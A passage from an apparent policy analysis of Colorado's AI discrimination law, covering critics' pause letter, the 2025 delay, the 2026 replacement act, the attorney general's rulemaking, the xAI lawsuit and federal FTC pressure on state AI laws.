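Later events support a narrower version of Kolas's warning. States kept regulating AI, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) and a December report from the trade group CCIA (2026) indicate, but Colorado's model did not catch on in the same way. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) describes a law that had seemed "poised to lead a wave" of comprehensive acts before states turned to a more cautious, piecemeal approach. Critics of the law could fairly reply that their warnings helped dissuade other states, and it is hard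 to know how many would have followed if Colorado's law had gone smoothly.

### What Kolas would do instead

Kolas thinks states regulate AI too much, but does not object to state power in general. In a 2023 article that The Buckeye Institute summarized, Kolas argued for letting states design their own visa programs for skilled workers. Kolas called states' overregulation of AI "big-government federalism" in a blog post that *"Big-Government Federalism" and Artificial Intelligence* quotes.

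The proposed remedy has shifted from state coordination toward federal law. While Kolas worked on privacy at the Buckeye Institute, the institute argued that Congress "cannot be trusted" to write good privacy rules and urged states to coordinate their own. It put the annual cost of uncoordinated privacy laws at $98 billion to $112 billion. By 2026, Kolas and the co-author wanted Congress to act on AI, and *The AI Terrible Ten* treats a national framework as the ideal solution. The change is understandable given how many AI bills states had introduced by then, but it does not address the institute's earlier doubt about Congress.

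The study's subtitle also refers to "Four Better Models". The executive summary praises Montana and Utah but does not list the four models. In the companion article, Kolas and the co-author recommended model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts legislation for states to adopt. One is a "right to compute" law, which Montana has passed and four other states were considering. It would require restrictions on AI to be "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling government interest". Courts reserve a test like that for laws that restrict fundamental rights, and a Colorado-style duty across eight fields might well fail it. Since Kolas recommends bills written for states to copy, the objection to "contagion" must be to the content of Colorado's law.

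Kolas's most detailed alternatives are in the health care report with Hederman, who also signed the August 2025 letter. The report has a section called "Legislating for Algorithmic Bias—and Other Regulatory Mistakes", so Kolas had rejected laws of this type before Colorado passed one. Hederman and Kolas emphasized how delay could harm patients, citing AI warnings of sepsis that had raised survival rates. That concern is serious for medical AI but less so for the Colorado law, which did not cover systems that the Food and Drug Administration had approved.

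They made five proposals, including that regulators be required to justify restrictions on new technology, that Congress supervise agencies more closely, and that states cooperate on privacy (The Buckeye Institute, 2024). They also wanted governments to rely on "soft law", meaning standards and guidance that are not legally binding. Colorado had partly done this already, since a company could use its compliance with a recognized voluntary framework as part of its defense.

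The fifth proposal was a regulatory sandbox for AI. In a typical sandbox, a company asks the state to waive particular rules for a limited time while it tests its product under official supervision. If the trial goes well, the state may change the rules for everyone. The Buckeye Institute had already urged Ohio, in its January 2024 brief *A Sandbox for Everything*, to open its sandbox to all industries and to arrange for federal regulators and the state to recognize each other's programs. The institute lists the brief on its page for Kolas but names no author, so only the AI proposal is certainly his.

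Nobody in the Colorado debate knew how often hiring software discriminates or what it costs to check, and a sandbox could have shown both. But a sandbox suits new products better than software that employers already use on thousands of applicants. It also works by waiving rules, so without an AI law it could suspend only older ones, possibly including those that Kolas relies on to protect consumers.

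Utah, one of the institute's two favored states, uses disclosure rules as well as experiments. According to Hayden, it has required some businesses since at least 2024 to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. It narrowed its law in 2025, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes. Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot is much easier than explaining to a rejected applicant how a score affected the decision.

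## The call for a pause, the delay and the replacement law

A federal law or a sandbox would have taken years to set up. The August 2025 letter had a more immediate aim, because the 2024 Act was due to take effect in just over five months. Colorado eventually cut the law back further than the signatories had asked, but gave businesses less time to prepare.

### What the signatories asked for

TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law* (2025) proposed a start date of August 2027, eighteen months later than planned. The delay would give legislators time to debate the law in their next session and the attorney general time to write detailed rules. The signatories also wanted lawmakers to "tune the scope, triggers, and safe harbors" so that the law dealt with serious risks and matched standards companies already followed.

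A safe harbor protects a company that takes certain steps. The 2024 Act already had two such provisions, the presumption of reasonable care and the defense for companies that fixed their own violations. The signatories did not explain what was wrong with these provisions or suggest new wording.

Their best evidence came from the state's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. They said it had found that the terms "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor" needed clarifying, and that its members agreed on streamlining assessments and aligning the Act with existing rules. These findings are reasons to amend the Act, but they justify a delay only if legislators can't amend it in time. That was a fair worry by August 2025, because one attempt had already failed.

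The Independence Institute sent the letter to the governor and legislature, according to *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law*, an article in Complete Colorado, which the institute publishes. This makes it somewhat more likely that the institute also drafted the letter.

Kolas does not seem to have commented publicly on the delay that followed or on the 2026 Act. The article Kolas co-wrote came out before the legislature replaced the 2024 Act.

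### The attorney general's case for a delay

The earlier attempt was Senate Bill 25-318, which legislators considered in spring 2025. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act, thought the bill was inadequate. *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025) recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix the main problems before the session ended.

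Weiser suggested that deployers might at first have to disclose only that they used AI in consequential decisions. Developers would do any impact assessments, since they design products for particular uses. He also warned that supervising so many deployers would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

He wanted to exempt startups from the assessments, including companies up to five years old that had raised no more than $10 million and had no more than $5 million in revenue.

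Weiser's testimony is better evidence for a pause than the letter, because he supported some regulation of AI and had no compliance costs to avoid. But he did not endorse the signatories' claim that current law was mostly enough. He saw state action as a second-best response to Congress's failure to lead.

The bill stalled, and the February 2026 start date stood.

### The special session

In August 2025, Governor Polis called legislators back to settle the matter before February, according to Arnold & Porter. The letter is dated August 21, the day the session opened. Reed Smith's *Colorado AI Act Delayed, Further Revisions Likely* notes that legislators proposed four amendments to the Act.

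The main contest was between House Bill 1008, which industry supported, and Senate Bill 4, the AI Sunshine Act, which consumer advocates backed. Senate Bill 4 was also meant to simplify the 2024 Act and reduce what businesses had to do, Government Technology reported, and more than fifty civil society organizations supported it, so by then even the Act's defenders accepted some changes.

The two sides explained the failure to agree differently. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* reports the consumer advocates' view that industry used the session to postpone the protections and ultimately weaken them. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports industry groups' argument that a rushed start could deter investment and impose significant costs across the state. It also reports that the Act's supporters, including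 its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had sought additional consumer protections.

Taft said both sides negotiated through the regular and special sessions without finding a satisfactory compromise. That account is probably fairer than blaming one side, although companies had less reason to concede anything once a delay was available.

Days before the session closed, Rodriguez proposed moving the start date instead. Lawmakers used Senate Bill 4 to make the change, and Polis signed it on August 28. It postponed the Act's requirements by five months, to June 30, 2026, without changing them. The signatories had asked for a delay of eighteen months and Weiser for twelve.

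The delay achieved one of the letter's purposes by letting legislators reconsider the law in their 2026 session, but it left the attorney general little time to write rules afterwards.

### What the 2026 Act changed

In October 2025, Polis convened a work group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. The resulting 2026 Act passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026), adding that the consumer protections were weaker than he would have liked. Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, 2026).

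The table compares the 2024 Act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, and both with the letter.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Did the letter request the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a tool is covered | Its output could alter a decision | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision | Yes |
| Fields covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services | Only a narrower scope in general |
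| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped | No |
| Risk program, impact assessment, yearly review | Required, with relief for some small deployers | Dropped | Only simpler assessments |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped | No |
| Notice before a decision | Given to the consumer | A prominent public notice is enough | No |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, with no fixed deadline | The decision and the tool's role in it, within 30 days | No |
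| Human review | If technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | No |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense the company had to prove | Usually 60 days after a warning | Only better safe harbors in general |
| Contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination | No rule | Void | No |

The closest match is the new test for which tools the law covers. The 2026 Act replaces "substantial factor" with a requirement that the technology "materially influence" the decision, so a score that a recruiter sees and ignores no longer counts.

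The 2026 Act also addresses much of the complaint about everyday tools by excluding advertising, routine scheduling and software that only summarizes information for human review. Its exemption for narrow procedural tasks no longer covers tools that make predictions about people, which closes the loophole Consumer Reports had criticized.

The 2026 Act is broader in another respect. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of AI, which was the 2024 Act's subject. ADMT means any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. Arnold & Porter warned that this definition could include conventional scoring tools. A simple program that gives applicants points for each year of experience might therefore be covered, even though it uses no machine learning.

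Some changes reduce duplication with other laws, as the task force had favored. A lender can use the notice it already sends under federal credit law if that notice also contains what Colorado requires. Health care organizations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most of the Act, except when they make employment decisions.

The signatories wanted streamlined assessments, but in the largest change, the legislature abolished them along with the duty of care. Existing law now governs discrimination, as the signatories thought it mostly should. However, the 2026 Act makes clear that a developer can share liability when its product contributes to unlawful discrimination in a use the developer intended. The developer cannot escape that liability through a contract with its customer.

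None of this shows that the letter influenced legislators. Polis, Weiser and the industry groups had asked for many of the same changes, and they all had more say in the outcome than the letter's nineteen outside signatories.

### The 200-person employer again

The employer with the résumé-scoring software would no longer need a risk management policy, a yearly impact assessment or a yearly check for discrimination. It could satisfy the first notice requirement with a prominent link on its application page.

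The company would still have to write to rejected applicants. If the score materially influenced all 950 rejections, the company would have thirty days after each one to describe the decision and the software's role in it, and to explain the applicant's rights. Applicants could then ask for the name of the software and the sources of their data, correct factual errors and request a human review. If one in twenty asked for a review, recruiters would again have about 48 cases a year, or fewer if some reviews were not commercially reasonable.

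The 2026 Act therefore removed most of the fixed paperwork but kept most of the work that grows with the number of applicants. The letter's warning about overwhelmed hiring departments applies to this per-applicant work, so the new law addresses the warning less than a reader might expect from the list of repealed duties.

A forty-person company that used the software as sold gains little, because the 2024 Act had already exempted it from the fixed paperwork. The 2026 Act has no exemption for small firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. The biggest savings go to companies just above the old fifty-employee limit and to larger ones.

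The replacement law also removes some of small developers' duties, including documenting discrimination risks and publishing a statement about their systems. They must still give customers instructions, known limitations and a description of the training data. The law does not include the startup exemption Weiser proposed, but it no longer requires the assessments he wanted startups to be exempt from.

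For applicants, the main loss is that no company has to look for discrimination in advance. The woman whose score fell because of an employment gap could still learn that software played a role in her rejection, but the employer would no longer have to check whether it rejected twice as many women as men.

### Rules and requests for more time

The legislature left important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin. It gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of a full-time employee's time.

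The department published draft rules on August 11, 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 and take comments until a hearing on October 26, but the revised draft is dated October 6. No final rules had appeared by early December.

The department's hardest question was how to tell whether a tool had materially influenced a decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August draft offered two competing tests, and the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

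Under the October draft, the department would presume that a tool's output influenced a hiring decision if the output was about the applicant, the recruiter reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. An employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this treats correlation as causation, since a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate tool. The objection is reasonable, but without some presumption, an employer could avoid the law by asserting that its recruiters never relied on the scores, and an applicant would have no way to check.

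Crenshaw also objected to naming every data source and to giving applicants their final scores, which he thought could help people reverse-engineer a model. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. Twelve months would push the start to about the end of 2027, later than even the letter had proposed. Technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

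The department responded to such requests by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw pointed out that this promise would not bind anyone later. The signatories' concern about timing has turned out to be justified. They wanted the attorney general to finish detailed rules well before companies had to comply, but companies will now have a few weeks at most to prepare.

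Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the proposed rules a positive step but argued that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

### The xAI lawsuit

A federal court order may give businesses a longer pause than the legislature did. On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued to block the 2024 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the Act violated the First Amendment and several other parts of the Constitution by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also challenged the exemption for uses of AI that increase diversity.

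The United States joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Its lawyers argued that companies would adjust their systems by race or sex to eliminate disparities, and that a law meant to prevent discrimination therefore required it.

Three days later, a magistrate judge granted a pause that the parties had jointly requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from investigating or taking enforcement action over violations of the 2024 Act, or of any replacement passed in the same session, until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The protection covers violations up to fourteen days after that ruling, and the wording does not limit it to xAI.

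The order gives xAI 28 days to file its request "after final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) took this to mean that the 28 days would begin with either final rules or a replacement law. On that reading, the deadline passed in June. The more natural reading is that the 28 days begin when final rules are adopted under whichever law is in force. The docket, as updated on November 16, shows no request from xAI and no ruling that it missed a deadline.

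If the department adopts its rules at the end of December, xAI would have until late January to file, and the judge would then need time to decide. Companies must comply from January 1, but the state could not pursue violations that occur in the law's first weeks, and perhaps months. The order does not affect existing discrimination law, so rejected applicants can still sue under that law.

The magistrate judge granted the pause mainly to save the parties the cost of litigating and did not rule on the merits. The legislature has since repealed the duty of care and the diversity exemption, so xAI would have to rewrite much of its case to challenge the 2026 Act.

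### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Kolas and a co-author had called on Congress to set national rules, but the Trump administration tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices applies when developers alter their models' outputs to satisfy state law, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

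The FTC published its answer in draft on July 1, 2026. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that a company may deceive its customers if it steers a system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a law such as Colorado's. For example, if the résumé vendor quietly adjusted its scores to bring the pass rates of men and women closer together, it might have misled an employer that expected the scores to predict only job performance.

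The commission concluded that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Arnold & Porter reported that the commission acknowledged Colorado's revisions to its Act but saw "many of the same concerns" in the new version, particularly in its liability provisions.

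The argument is weaker against the 2026 Act than against the 2024 Act. The new law does not require developers to change any output, and the commission accepted that a company might avoid deception by describing its model truthfully. A vendor that disclosed its adjustment could probably satisfy both governments. The liability the commission objected to comes from Colorado's ordinary discrimination law, so the commission's reasoning could also undermine the existing protections that the August 2025 signatories considered sufficient in most cases.

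The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment with Colorado and other states on the proposal on July 31, the last day for comments. No final policy statement had appeared by early December, and even if one did, the courts would still decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.
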